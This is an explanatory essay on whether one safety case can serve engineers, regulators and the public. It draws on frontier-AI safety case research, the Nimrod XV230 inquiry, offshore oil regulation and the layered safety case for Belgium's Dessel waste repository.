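# Whether one AI safety case can serve engineers, regulators and the public

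## What a safety case is and what its three groups of readers need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting, together with the evidence that supports it. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, usually before a major decision such as opening a plant or releasing a product, and a reviewer examines it before anyone decides. Nuclear operators, railways, offshore oil companies, defence ministries and makers of self-driving cars use safety cases. Since 2024, researchers, governments and several developers have taken up the idea for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

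Engineers, regulators and members of the public use a safety case to make different decisions. Whether a single case can serve all of them depends on what each group needs from it and on what counts as a single case.

In a safety case, a claim is an assertion about the system. *Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) issues to its inspectors, gives the example that a reactor's fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Evidence is the body of facts that bears on the claim, such as calculations, experiments or operating records. The argument is the reasoning that connects the two, and it is the easiest part to leave out. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a draft safety case for an AI system that presents evidence for the claim of no risk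 of novel cyberattack but doesn't explain why that evidence is enough.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, add two more parts, an objective and a scope. The objective defines "safe enough", for instance as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a disaster. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds. They also presume that the system is unsafe until somebody argues convincingly that it is safe. A folder of test reports or a checklist of good practices that the developer has followed is therefore not a safety case, because neither explains why the system is safe enough.

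### A worked example

Buhl and colleagues sketched a safety case for an imaginary model that anyone with a free online account could use. They offered it as an illustration and did not claim it was sound. The version below reduces it to two sub-claims.

| Part | Content | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Top claim | Released in this way, the model has a yearly probability below one in ten million of causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths. | Sub-claims A and B |
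| Sub-claim A | A model below certain capability limits ("red lines") is not capable enough to cause such an event. | A report identifying the risks; a consultation with experts on where the limits belong |
| Sub-claim B | This model stays below every one of those limits. | Capability tests, with the script that ran them; a report by outside testers who attacked the model |
| Assumption | Improvements after release stay within a margin, which allows for a year of better prompting and supporting software and a set amount of further training. | A forecast of later gains |

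If A, B and the assumption are all true, the top claim follows. A reader who doubts the top claim has to doubt A, B or the assumption, and can say which.

Suppose that fourteen months after release the developer connects the model to much better supporting software, and its abilities grow past the margin. Sub-claim A is unaffected because the limits have not changed, but sub-claim B now relies on tests of a weaker system than the one in use. The top claim has lost half its support, so the developer must write a new case, as the sketch stipulates. Traceability is the ability to follow a statement down to its evidence, and a change in evidence up to the statements it affects.

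The example's layout also makes it easy to see that sub-claim A is a weak step. No capability test measures a yearly probability of one in ten million, so sub-claim A has to connect test scores to that number, and it does so largely through expert judgement. Buhl and colleagues expect early cases to use a looser objective instead of such figures, or to treat the capability limits themselves as a proxy for risk. They also expect this type of argument, which they call an inability argument, to stop working once models pass those limits. A case then has to show that safeguards hold or that the model will not use its capabilities to do harm, and in 2024 they found no well-established methods for supporting either claim.

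### From reactors and oil platforms to AI models

Britain created its nuclear inspectorate after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*, the inspectors spent the 1960s mainly on the construction and operation of the first generation of civil power reactors. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 restricts reactors to licensed sites, and one of the standard licence conditions requires the operator to produce and maintain an adequate safety case, according to Wilkinson's *Safety Cases* (2002). Feakins and colleagues therefore date the formal introduction of safety cases to 1965.

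The offshore oil industry adopted safety cases much later, after the Piper Alpha disaster of 6 July 1988 killed 167 people and destroyed a major North Sea production platform. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, says its offshore safety case regulations, in force from 31 May 1993, carried out some of the main recommendations of Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster. According to the government's statement to Parliament (Hansard, 1990), Cullen proposed that the operator keep primary responsibility for safety and prepare a comprehensive case, which the regulator would review continuously. Baily reports in *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (1996) that operators had finished putting the regime in place by November 1995, with a case for each installation that the regulator had to accept before operations.

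Wilkinson, who worked in offshore safety for the Australian government, thought the main benefit came from preparing the case, not from the finished document. While writing the case for a platform built in the 1970s, one operator discovered excessive lengths of pressure-relief pipework without emergency shutdown valves, and spent about £6 million on modifications. An engineer who had to describe the platform step by step noticed the valves were missing, without any involvement from the regulator.

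The idea spread to frontier AI in 2024. Feakins and colleagues trace this to two papers from that year, one by Clymer and colleagues and one that Buhl and colleagues published in October. Both papers justify the method by its record in older industries. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, started a research programme on safety cases that year, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies.

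Drawing on the field of safety assurance, Feakins and colleagues object that AI researchers adopted the name "safety case" without much of the practice. Many AI safety cases, they argue, amount to a statement at release that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and found none. Aerospace engineers call an aircraft safe to fly because of design decisions they made over years to reduce the chance of harm, and a test flight without a crash is only one part of the evidence. If AI safety cases adopt none of that practice, the record of the older industries does not support them. The objection is fairer to the literature as a whole than to Buhl and colleagues, who tell developers to start the case while planning a training run and to update it after release, though they give the subject little space. Updating matters because a case that describes a model only on its release day is of little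 use to an engineer who alters the model three months later.

### What each group decides

An engineer consults a safety case to learn whether a change breaks something the argument depends on. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the AI Security Institute, gives the example of an incident team dealing with a jailbreak (a way of getting a model past its safeguards) posted on social media. The team uses the safety case the developer wrote at release to decide whether the existing safeguards are sufficient. An engineering team could do the same when deciding whether to train a model to refuse questions about robbing a bank.

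British nuclear guidance puts these readers first. ONR's new guide tells inspectors to expect a case that meets the needs of the operator, its "owner and prime user", and also allows for independent review. It lists the users as the people who run and maintain the plant, the managers who make decisions about it, and the technical staff who write and maintain the case. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) presents the guide as a step towards cases that operators actively use, rather than documents they produce mainly to satisfy the regulatory process. ONR evidently thinks some operators have been writing for the inspector, and an appendix to the guide gives the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft in 2006 as an example of where that can lead.

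A safety case meets an engineer's needs if the engineer can find every claim that a proposed change affects. In the worked example, an engineer can trace the effect of better supporting software to the assumption, then to sub-claim B, and then to the top claim. If the assumption had been left unstated, the case would still contain all the test reports, and the engineer would find nothing wrong.

A regulator decides whether to permit the activity, and on what conditions. Wilkinson notes that once the British offshore regulator has accepted a safety case, it becomes an offence to run the installation differently from how the case describes. He divides the regulator's work into judging whether the analysis is reasonable and the controls can work, and then checking whether people on the installation apply those controls. The check is necessary because inspectors have found well-run installations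 with poor safety cases, and poor installations whose cases made conditions look rather better than they were.

According to Buhl and colleagues, a reviewer checks whether the sub-claims, if true, imply the objective, then whether the evidence supports each of them, and repeats selected pieces of the work, for example by rerunning some of the capability tests. That takes expertise, time, powers to demand information and access to the model. The regulator's test is therefore whether a regulator can follow every claim down to its evidence and challenge it there. If a developer reports the result of a capability test but withholds the script, the regulator can follow sub-claim B but cannot challenge it.

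The public's position is harder to describe, since members of the public rarely have a formal decision to make about a safety case. They decide as neighbours, customers and voters whether to accept a risk or object to it. The older schemes hardly treat them as readers, and ONR's list of users does not include them. Wilkinson describes the strategy for hazardous sites that a British expert committee proposed in 1976, after an explosion at a chemical plant at Flixborough killed 28 people. The strategy places the public under mitigation, as people who should be warned about the hazards and told what to do in an emergency. Wilkinson regards a competent regulator as essential partly because those who may suffer from an accident need confidence in its judgements. On this view, the public relies on the regulator to read the safety case.

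For AI, Buhl and colleagues go a little further, advising developers to consider sharing versions of their safety cases, possibly with parts removed, with outside researchers and the public. But they also list poor transparency as a drawback of safety cases. Rules are typically public, clear and of manageable length, whereas a safety case may be long, technical and partly secret, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the regulator has reviewed it properly. They suggest that regulators publish guidance on how they review cases, explain individual decisions, or submit to audits themselves. Each of these would add a separate document alongside the case, written by someone other than the developer.

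A lay reader has as much standing as any expert on one part of a safety case, the judgment of how much risk is acceptable. Engineering can't settle whether one chance in ten million per year of a thousand deaths is "safe enough", because that depends on what people are willing to bear. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge something close to this when they list public input among the ways of justifying capability limits. To take part in that discussion, people don't need to understand the test scripts. They need the figure, an idea of how firm it is, and some reason to trust whoever stands behind it. The test for lay readers is therefore whether someone without training in the field can, after reading the case, say what is claimed, what is uncertain and who has checked it. In the example, a good answer would mention that experts judged where the limits belong, that later improvements might exceed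 the forecast, and that outsiders attacked the model while the developer ran the capability tests.

One can observe the result of each test by giving the case to a reader of the right kind and questioning them. Few industries seem to do this routinely. ONR's guide gives the lack of a usability test as one possible reason why some cases use language that their own users cannot understand. There is also little evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer. Buhl and colleagues concede that there are few empirical studies, though practitioners mostly consider the method effective.

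A case can fail one test because it passes another. Adding the full test script helps the regulator but gives the lay reader too much to read. A two-page summary may suit the lay reader but leave out the path that the engineer needs. Some details also create an information hazard, meaning that true information does harm once it is public. For example, a regulator should examine a list of the attacks that came closest to succeeding, but an attacker would also like to have that list.

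### Three meanings of "one safety case"

"One safety case" can mean one argument, one document or one published text. One argument is a single set of claims and evidence from which everything anyone reads about the system's safety derives. One document is a single file, possibly confidential, that both engineers and regulators work from. One published text is a single text that everyone, including the public, may read in full.

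Even official usage varies. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) applies the term "safety case" both to all of an operator's documentation and to any subset of it that the operator submits. ONR assumes in its guide that a case typically consists of multiple documents, so a single document is not the norm even in the nuclear industry, where the method began. ONR is stricter about the unity of the argument. When a site has several safety cases, it expects the connections between them to be clear and a demonstration of safety for the whole site to be evident.

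In practice, a safety case can be one argument without being one document. A developer may keep a master case, the full internal version, and draw from it a technical file for the authority and a short account for the public. Conversely, a single published text contains two arguments if its summary expresses more confidence than its body supports. The engineer's test requires a single argument, because when something changes, no engineer will check a claim that appears only in the regulator's copy. One published text is the most demanding of the three meanings and immediately raises problems with trade secrets and information hazards. Buhl and colleagues assume that safety cases for frontier AI will contain proprietary and sensitive material, and that whoever receives them must be able to store them securely.

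Older industries have dealt with the conflict through four arrangements:

- Layers: the operator sets out one safety case at several levels of detail, each traceable to the one beneath it, as happens with nuclear waste repositories and power stations.
- Split custody: the maker keeps most of the records, the authority sees a part of them and the public receives much less, as in aviation.
- Redaction: the operator or the authority releases the document itself with some passages removed and the rest as written, as for reactors and hazardous sites.
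- Separate public documents: someone writes a new text for people outside the field, as with medical products and automated vehicles.

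## When a safety case written for approval fails its engineers

An organisation needs a safety case that its own engineers use before it can share one among several groups of readers. The RAF had a safety case for the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969, but very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft knew the case existed. Three organisations had worked on it, and its list of hazards included the one that destroyed a Nimrod in 2006.

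### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, the aircraft Nimrod XV230 caught fire and exploded over Helmand province, Afghanistan, soon after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had most probably overflowed during the refuelling and touched a hot-air duct in a lower-fuselage compartment that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led an independent inquiry, published as *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He blamed design flaws that the manufacturers had introduced in three stages between about 1969 and 1989, and concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger in time to save the aircraft.

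The Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, divides the work on the safety case into three phases between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, by then the aircraft's manufacturer, carried out the first two. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team carried out the third, and the defence company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. According to the Review, the Ministry's team made the final decisions about the risks, so Haddon-Cave (2017) oversimplified when he described the case as entirely outsourced in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers.

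The process broke down over Hazard H73, the danger of a catastrophic fire at the hot-air duct. BAE's staff did not assess it properly and left it both "Open" and "Unclassified". When BAE handed over its work, 40% of the hazards were open and 30% were unclassified, with some overlap. At the handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards were still open or unclassified. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team signed it off too, without reading them carefully, and later rated H73 "Tolerable".

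Another chance to catch the fault came in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on a different Nimrod. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a wake-up call. With a usable safety case, an engineer who heard about the rupture could have looked up the matching hazard and asked why anyone considered it tolerable. The engineers at RAF Kinloss, where the fleet was based, were in no position to do this because they had taken no part in writing the case, and few of them had heard of it.

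The Nimrod case almost completely failed the engineer's test from the previous section. Better access to the case would not have fixed BAE's analysis, which Haddon-Cave found riddled with errors and which did not address the missing fire suppression. But a maintenance engineer needs no training in safety cases to understand the word "Open" beside a fire hazard as a warning. None of the people who read that warning acted on it, and it never reached others who might have.

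The day after the report was published, BAE accepted full responsibility for failings in how it had applied its own procedures, in its *Statement in response to Haddon-Cave Report into loss of Nimrod XV230* (2009). Chapter 13 of The Nimrod Review describes how cuts and repeated reorganisation weakened the Ministry's airworthiness regime, while the body responsible for supporting aircraft pursued a 20% reduction in costs over five years. Under those conditions, the Ministry might well have neglected a better safety case too.

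### Haddon-Cave's diagnosis

Behind the individual errors, Haddon-Cave found a general assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this expect to learn little from writing a safety case, so they write it to comply. Most of his twelve criticisms of military safety cases follow from writing for that purpose.

Project teams handed the writing to consultants, some of whom had never visited the type of aircraft in question. The consultants produced long, repetitive documents, often to justify their invoices and give the report what he calls a "thud factor". They gave minor hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. For older aircraft, they described the original design and ignored decades of wear. Auditors then checked whether the consultants had followed the process and paid little attention to whether the content was right.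 The finished case went onto a shelf or into a database that front-line staff could not easily open.

Railway witnesses had made similar complaints a few years earlier to Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiries into Piper Alpha and the Ladbroke Grove train crash. Haddon-Cave quotes several of them. A senior railway inspector called the use of outside consultants to write safety cases "completely ineffective". A former inspector said that auditors chased paper trails and seldom asked whether the case itself was adequate. Executives who had involved their employees told Cullen they were surprised at how valuable the contributions were. The same faults appeared in rail and military aviation, under different regulators, so they are hard to blame on one careless contractor.

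### One short case, or one document for everybody?

Haddon-Cave recommended keeping the safety case but renaming it the "Risk Case", to remind its writers that they are managing risk and not assuming safety. He said it should be succinct, home-grown (produced in-house), accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite". Each aircraft type would have one Risk Case for its whole life, backed by one risk register. Front-line maintainers and operators would have a major role in writing the case and keeping it current.

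However, he recommended that the case be "owned by the Regulator" rather than by the operators. British military practice has since moved ownership closer to the people who fly. According to the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, the case for an aircraft in military service belongs to an operating duty holder, a named individual who answers for the risk to life. The regulator sits in a separate part of the Ministry, so that no one both prepares the argument and declares it acceptable. This arrangement seems better, because a regulator that owns a case has to review its own work, and the Nimrod case had already suffered from reviewers who were too comfortable with its authors.

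Haddon-Cave's recommendations on safety cases favour a single argument. With one risk case and one register, the technician and the regulator can't be working from different accounts of which hazards are open. The recommendations also come close to favouring a single document, at least for readers inside defence. But a short document cannot hold all the evidence for a complex aircraft. For the railways, Cullen had thought it enough for a safety case to name the methods used and say where to find the details. The Military Aviation Authority's manual formalises a similar division. It reserves "safety case" for the whole argument with all its supporting material, and uses "safety case report" for a concise summary at a given moment, such as before trials or entry into service. The armed forces therefore have one argument in several documents. Haddon-Cave's recommendations do not mention the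 public among the readers of a safety case.

A short version of a safety case can also mislead, as it did with the Nimrod. The people who signed off BAE's work relied on a presentation that left out the most important fact. A summary helps an engineer only if it includes the unfinished work. Making safety cases shorter doesn't guarantee better ones either. Well after the Review, the Military Aviation Authority still found that many cases contained evidence but no argument connecting it to the claim.

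### Whether arguing for safety biases the argument

Haddon-Cave criticised how people used safety cases but called the method invaluable. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, doubts the method itself, and *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) calls her probably its most prominent critic. Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016, cited elsewhere as 2011) examines how regulators use the method. Her chief objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. An engineer whose job is to show that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so, and may give too little weight to signs of danger.

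The objection also applies to the reviewer. In Ladkin and Rae (2014), *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Rae summarises Leveson as suggesting that a safety case draws the regulator into the mindset of the people presenting the evidence, when the regulator ought to be their adversary. If Leveson is right, sharing one case among engineers, regulators and the public would make the problem worse, because all three would start from the same author's selection of facts and be less likely to notice what the author had overlooked.

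The Nimrod accident only partly supports her argument. The project team rated a catastrophic hazard "Tolerable" because they believed the aircraft was safe, which looks strongly like confirmation bias. But that belief came from 30 years of flying and predated the safety case. BAE had also recorded the contrary evidence, the open hazards, but withheld it from the customer. The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* cites the accident as an example of a "paperwork culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety but do little to achieve it. Haddon-Cave described the regime of the time in similar terms, but he recommended that the Ministry keep safety cases, so his findings can't be treated as a rejection of the method.

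Tim Kelly, who studied safety cases at the University of York, had described many of the same faults before Leveson's paper appeared. In an article that Haddon-Cave recommended to the nuclear engineers, he lists seven traps for authors. One is the apologetic case, which explains away a known defect because redesign would cost too much. Another is to claim in a neat diagram that the developer has acceptably mitigated every hazard, while citing a hazard log that shows a less tidy situation. Kelly also warns that organisations employ people who can build an argument but too few who can attack one. He sees these as failures to do the job properly, and his remedy is a more honest argument, challenged by a skilled opponent.

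Kelly and his colleague John McDermid also proposed changing what the author sets out to prove. Because no system is absolutely safe, they said the case should argue that "the risks are controlled" and point out where they aren't yet. This is an improvement, because an author who has to list the uncontrolled risks must look for them. But it doesn't fully answer Leveson, because the author would still like to conclude that the risks are controlled. The project team reached a version of that conclusion when it called H73 tolerable.

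Others have replied by questioning whether the bias is specific to safety cases. In the 2014 exchange, Ladkin asked why the designated engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the American regulator did not suffer from it "in spades". A contributor to the same list, in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, reported that assessors worked much the same way under both systems, and that some companies presented identical arguments for the same equipment to each. These are impressions from experienced people, and Ladkin wrote his before the 737 MAX crashes, which exposed serious problems with delegated approval. Even if accurate, they suggest that the bias may be just as common elsewhere, which would not make safety cases more reliable.

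*Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* disputes Leveson's description of goal-based regulation as aiming at measurable outcomes. British employers must ensure safety so far as is reasonably practicable, which sets no numerical target. This difference has some bearing on bias, because an author can stop once the calculated risk falls below a numerical target, whereas under the British duty a reviewer can always ask what else the operator could reasonably do.

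Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who favour safety cases, give the most balanced answer to the criticisms. They reject some as resting on false premises, such as the idea that developers only ever write the case at the end of a project. But they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible and regard the question of whether safety cases work as largely unanswered. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, is more pessimistic, holding that earlier research shows that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce an unbiased safety case. For healthcare, Sujan et al. (2016) suggest using the case to set out the risks instead of to demonstrate acceptable safety to a regulator. That would remove much of the pressure to please an approver, but the regulator would need another document to base a decision on.

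The exchange supports having a safety case read by at least one person whose job is to prove it wrong. QinetiQ had roughly that job for the Nimrod but didn't open the reports.

### Whether diagrams help readers

Advocates have tried to make safety arguments easier to follow by drawing them as diagrams. In the most widely adopted method, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), an author puts each claim in a box and draws arrows to the supporting claims and evidence below it. A GSN diagram for the Nimrod might have had a box that read "the risk of fire at the hot-air duct is controlled". An empty space below it would have shown that no evidence supported the claim.

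The Military Aviation Authority warns that a reader of a long prose argument can get lost among cross-references or not see how a passage relates to the overall claim. Tables show clearly which evidence goes with which claim, but make it hard to see how the claims fit together in a complex system. According to *Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019), the main benefit organisations report from Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical alternative, is that all the key stakeholders understand the argument better.

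That is what users reported, but Haddon-Cave's experience was different. He had seen GSN diagrams several yards long and warned that complexity can give false comfort. Kelly, although he helped develop the notation, lists the "illusion of pictures" among his seven traps because coloured and hyperlinked charts can make authors and readers overconfident. A reader may miss a weak argument because the diagram is easy to follow.

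To separate understanding from confidence, one has to test readers. Researchers have done this with technical documents that resemble safety arguments, and the results are mixed:

| Experiment | What participants read | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volden-Freberg and Erdogan (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Comprehensibility of Graphical Security Risk Models* | Diagrams of security threats, with the risks marked either in text or in graphics | Two separate groups, one for each format | Equal comprehension; the graphics group took 23% less time per task on average |
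| Scanniello, Staron and colleagues (2014) | Software requirements, with or without added diagrams | 87 bachelor's and master's students in Italy and Sweden | Better comprehension with diagrams; no difference in time |

In the first experiment, readers were faster but understood no more, and the second found the reverse. Neither experiment used a safety argument, and differences in their materials may explain the conflicting results. Volden-Freberg and Erdogan gave both groups a diagram and varied only the annotations, whereas Scanniello and colleagues compared documents with and without diagrams.

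The choice of participants further limits the evidence. Students also made up the samples in two other studies of security risks in tables and diagrams, with 69 and 83 participants, and in a small experiment in which sixteen undergraduates answered questions about aviation and railway software standards. Extracting the right fact from an unfamiliar diagram shows some skill in reading diagrams, but the students' scores are a poor guide to how an aircraft technician with years of knowledge about the equipment would do, or a member of the public who may have no technical background. Retrieving a fact also doesn't require noticing that a claim lacks support, which was the skill that mattered most in the Nimrod case.

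For now, the main evidence that one diagram can serve every stakeholder comes from its users' own statements. An operator could test the claim with little effort by giving the diagram to a few maintainers and asking them which hazards are still unresolved.

### Offshore workers as readers

If the Kinloss engineers had a right to be consulted, nobody respected it. Workers on British oil and gas platforms have had such rights in law since the Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations, *1989 No. 971* (1989), came into force the year after Piper Alpha. The regulations entitle the workforce, including contractors, to elect safety representatives. According to Step Change in Safety's *The SI971 Elected Safety Representative*, each representative represents no more than 40 people and can contact HSE, the offshore regulator, directly.

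When safety cases became compulsory offshore, amendments to these rules gave the representatives access to them. A representative may see the full case and is entitled to a written summary of its main features, which must include details of any remedial work and the date by which the operator will finish it. BAE withheld this kind of information at the Nimrod handover when it did not disclose how many hazards remained open. HSE also instructs its inspectors to check whether the information given to representatives is comprehensive enough and suits their needs, so inspectors have to consider the case from a worker's point of view as well as their own.

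According to HSE, operators must not only give workers access to the finished case but also consult their safety representatives while preparing, revising and reviewing it, and must describe in the case how they did so. New regulations in 2005 added the duty to consult on revisions and reviews. HSE's *Duty holder consultation with safety representatives in safety cases* gave operators until April 2009 to update their cases to reflect this. The updates did not need HSE's acceptance, but its inspectors could ask to see them at any time.

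These rules treat the workforce as a separate reader with its own needs. Platform workers, like the public, bear a risk that somebody else has judged acceptable, but they also know from daily experience whether a valve sticks or whether a night shift follows the procedure in the safety case. They may know this better than the onshore engineers who wrote the case. Haddon-Cave quotes a similar point about the Nimrod from the RAF's Commander-in-Chief Air Command, who said that air and ground crews know most about how the aircraft are really operated and have the greatest personal interest in their safety. That interest also partly answers Leveson, since a worker who might die in a fire has little reason to confirm that the fire risk is tolerable.

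People who have the right to read a safety case may still find it hard to read. Offshore cases can run to more than 800 pages, and some in the industry fear that only regulators and safety professionals can use them. DNV's *The problem with safety cases* reports that several operators have written "slimline" versions for their workforce, which cost extra to produce and maintain. DNV's reviews and audits also found that operators can often miss minor changes when updating the full case. A slimline version gives them a second document to keep current, and if they correct only one, the workforce and the regulator will have slightly different descriptions of the same platform.

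## One case in layers: nuclear waste repositories and power stations

A layered case combines a short version for a platform worker or a neighbour with the full version that an inspector needs. The neighbour can stop after ten pages, while the inspector continues to the laboratory results. Both have read the same argument, provided the levels agree.

Belgium has tried this on a large scale. At Dessel, in the province of Antwerp, the national radioactive waste agency ONDRAF/NIRAS (NIRAS) is building an above-ground repository for low- and intermediate-level waste, most of it short-lived. Workers will seal the waste in concrete blocks and stack the blocks in concrete modules, which will eventually lie under a multi-layer cover. The plans include about 350 years of supervision.

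### Four levels at Dessel

*Communication on the Safety Case for a Deep Geological Repository* (2017), a report by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), includes a Belgian account of how NIRAS arranged the safety case.

| Level | Document | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A brochure, *Het Veiligheidsdossier* | Explains the safety principles, strategy and monitoring to people new to the project |
| 2 | A summary of the safety report | Gives the main lines of the argument |
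| 3 | The safety report, in 17 chapters | Gives the regulator the basis for its decision |
| 4 | In-depth technical reports | Support the levels above |

The whole file runs to more than 20,000 pages. The labels can be confusing because the brochure and the file have the same Dutch name. *The Long-term Radiological Safety of a Surface Disposal Facility for Low-level Waste* (2012), an earlier peer review that the NEA organised, also numbers the levels differently. It places two overview reports, one technical and one non-technical, at Level 1, and the safety report at Level 2. "Level 2" can therefore mean either the summary or the 17-chapter safety report.

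For that review, seven specialists examined key parts of a November 2011 draft. They found the documents well structured for different audiences, and generally clear and traceable. They also sent NIRAS more than 300 written questions. The more they talked to NIRAS staff, the clearer it became to them that the safety report did not fully represent the agency's work. NIRAS applied for its licence in January 2013. According to World Nuclear News' *Permits granted for Belgian waste facilities*, the regulator, FANC, declared the file incomplete and asked about 300 more questions. NIRAS answered the last of them at the end of 2017 and filed the completed version in February 2019.

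Any review raises questions, and some of FANC's called for additions as well as explanations. But the peer reviewers' complaint was about work that NIRAS had already done. Layers don't help even an expert if nobody has included the evidence in the layer the expert is reading.

The reviewers also wrote their findings in layers, with a short statement for policy makers, a longer chapter for decision-makers and the interested public, and a detailed chapter for specialists. In the short statement they called NIRAS's long-term safety strategy and "safety assessment methodology" mainly credible and robust. The same sentence in the longer chapter omits the word "methodology" and so endorses the assessment itself, although the team had been unable to review all the details of the results and had suggested further calculations that might or might not confirm them. This was probably an editing slip,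 but it changed the key message between two layers of a single volume written by seven reviewers.

### Following one claim through the levels

The water table at Dessel is on average only one to two metres below the surface, so part of the case has to show that groundwater will stay away from the waste. Several documents address this claim for readers with very different backgrounds.

NIRAS-Belgoprocess (2026) explained in a newspaper for local residents that the modules will stand on a raised bed 2.6 metres thick, made of 60 centimetres of gravel topped with two metres of sand and cement. It said the bed will keep the ground beneath the modules stable and make contact with the groundwater impossible.

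The 2012 peer reviewers described a bed of the same dimensions, but they gave its purpose as "to minimise the risk of water entering the disposal facility from below". An engineer would immediately notice that this wording allows for residual risk, the risk that remains after all the safeguards are in place, whereas a claim of impossibility does not.

*The safety concept for the Dessel surface repository*, a talk for a technical audience by Vermariën, Cool and Bastiaens (2023), lists the parts of the foundation, including a support slab, columns, the sand-cement embankment, the gravel layer and an improved layer of soil. The evidence for how the embankment will perform comes partly from tests the contractor still had to carry out in June 2026. The contractor must build a trial area of 10 by 25 metres, lay the sand-cement in 25-centimetre layers, and measure how well it compacts and how much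 weight it bears. A laboratory will then test samples for properties such as how easily water passes through them.

The residents' newspaper also describes these tests, so NIRAS wasn't hiding them. It explains that both the sand-cement and the clay mixed into the soil below can hold back radioactive substances, which the designers would hardly need if they thought nothing could escape. A resident who read the whole article carefully could work out that "impossible" is too strong, but most people won't read a local newspaper that carefully.

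The comparison is imperfect, because the reviewers were describing a design from 2011 and NIRAS may have gathered better evidence since. The newspaper is also a different text from the brochure at the top of the layered case. But a resident cannot tell whether the agency has become more certain or the writer has dropped a condition. Someone who has read that contact is impossible also has little reason to ask how likely it is, or to follow the layers down to the evidence.

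Other writers then add layers that the agency doesn't control. *Two green hills on top of light and medium radioactive waste* (2025), an article on the federal website Focus on Belgium, tells readers near the top that "Absolute safety is guaranteed." The safety case could not support that sentence. For example, the 2012 reviewers had questioned the assumption that no crack would run right through the concrete in the first 350 years, and asked NIRAS to show how much of this cracking the repository could tolerate. Engineers normally argue this way, accepting that something may go wrong and showing that people would still be safe. A summary can explain that in a sentence or two, but this article promises absolute safety instead.

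### What the local partnerships understood

NIRAS worked through local partnerships as well as documents. In 1998 the Belgian government decided that interested municipalities should help develop the disposal projects, and partnerships formed in several of them. Two have stayed involved, STORA in Dessel and MONA in neighbouring Mol. Each has had 50 to 70 active members, two paid staff and funding from NIRAS.

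The members began by studying the technical concept and setting conditions for accepting the waste. According to the 2012 NEA review, they also proposed three design features: the inspection rooms beneath the modules, the fixed steel roof that will keep off the weather while workers place the waste, and concrete disposal packages. These proposals are the best evidence that some local people understood the project well, because suggesting a sensible inspection room requires knowing what might need inspecting.

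After the government chose Dessel in 2006, the partnerships had less to decide. NIRAS wanted their members to understand the safety case, so it continued the monthly meetings at which an expert introduced a subject and answered questions. Between October 2010 and December 2011 the subjects included earthquakes, an aircraft crash, and the amount of radioactivity the site can hold, which took three evenings in each town. In June 2011 the members in Mol heard an explanation of the waste inventory and the criteria that the waste must meet. The explanation confused some of them, and in December a different NIRAS expert explained it again. If NIRAS had used a brochure instead, it would not have seen that people were confused.

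A staff member of one partnership wrote that 90% of the members present had understood 90% of what they heard, though he admitted that the explanations sometimes stayed too technical. The estimate is encouraging, but nobody tested it, and his organisation was responsible for informing people. He also didn't specify which 10% the members missed. Missing a detail about the inspection robot would matter little, but missing the assumption about cracks would matter more because the conclusion partly rests on it.

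According to the Belgian account in the 2017 NEA report, no one measured how the wider public received the brochure. The account assumes that the messages came across because NIRAS and the partnerships had used many different channels, but this shows only that they sent the messages, not what people took from them. It also says that the active members had become "semi-specialists" after years of meetings, so their understanding was no guide to anyone else's, and that the people at meetings were mostly regulars.

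This weakens the only check NIRAS made on the brochure, which was to ask partnership members to comment on a draft. They were well placed to spot mistakes, but the brochure was for people unfamiliar with the project, and many of the members had already attended evening sessions on the same topics. A dozen residents who had never been to a meeting would have been better test readers, and NIRAS could have given them the lay reader's test from the first section.

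### A short argument with an open route to the details

The 2017 report came from a group of NEA members that included developers, regulators and research organisations. The group advised that when documents are written at several levels, the emphasis may change with the audience, but the key messages must stay consistent with the overall safety case. They warned that very large documents, though technical readers need them, can strike other people as "an attempt to overwhelm". They suggested dividing the documentation into a fairly short, readable part that brings all the safety arguments together and another that gives a traceable route to the details. That route should end in a publicly accessible collection of technical reports, and perhaps the data too, so that nobody feels the developer is withholding information.

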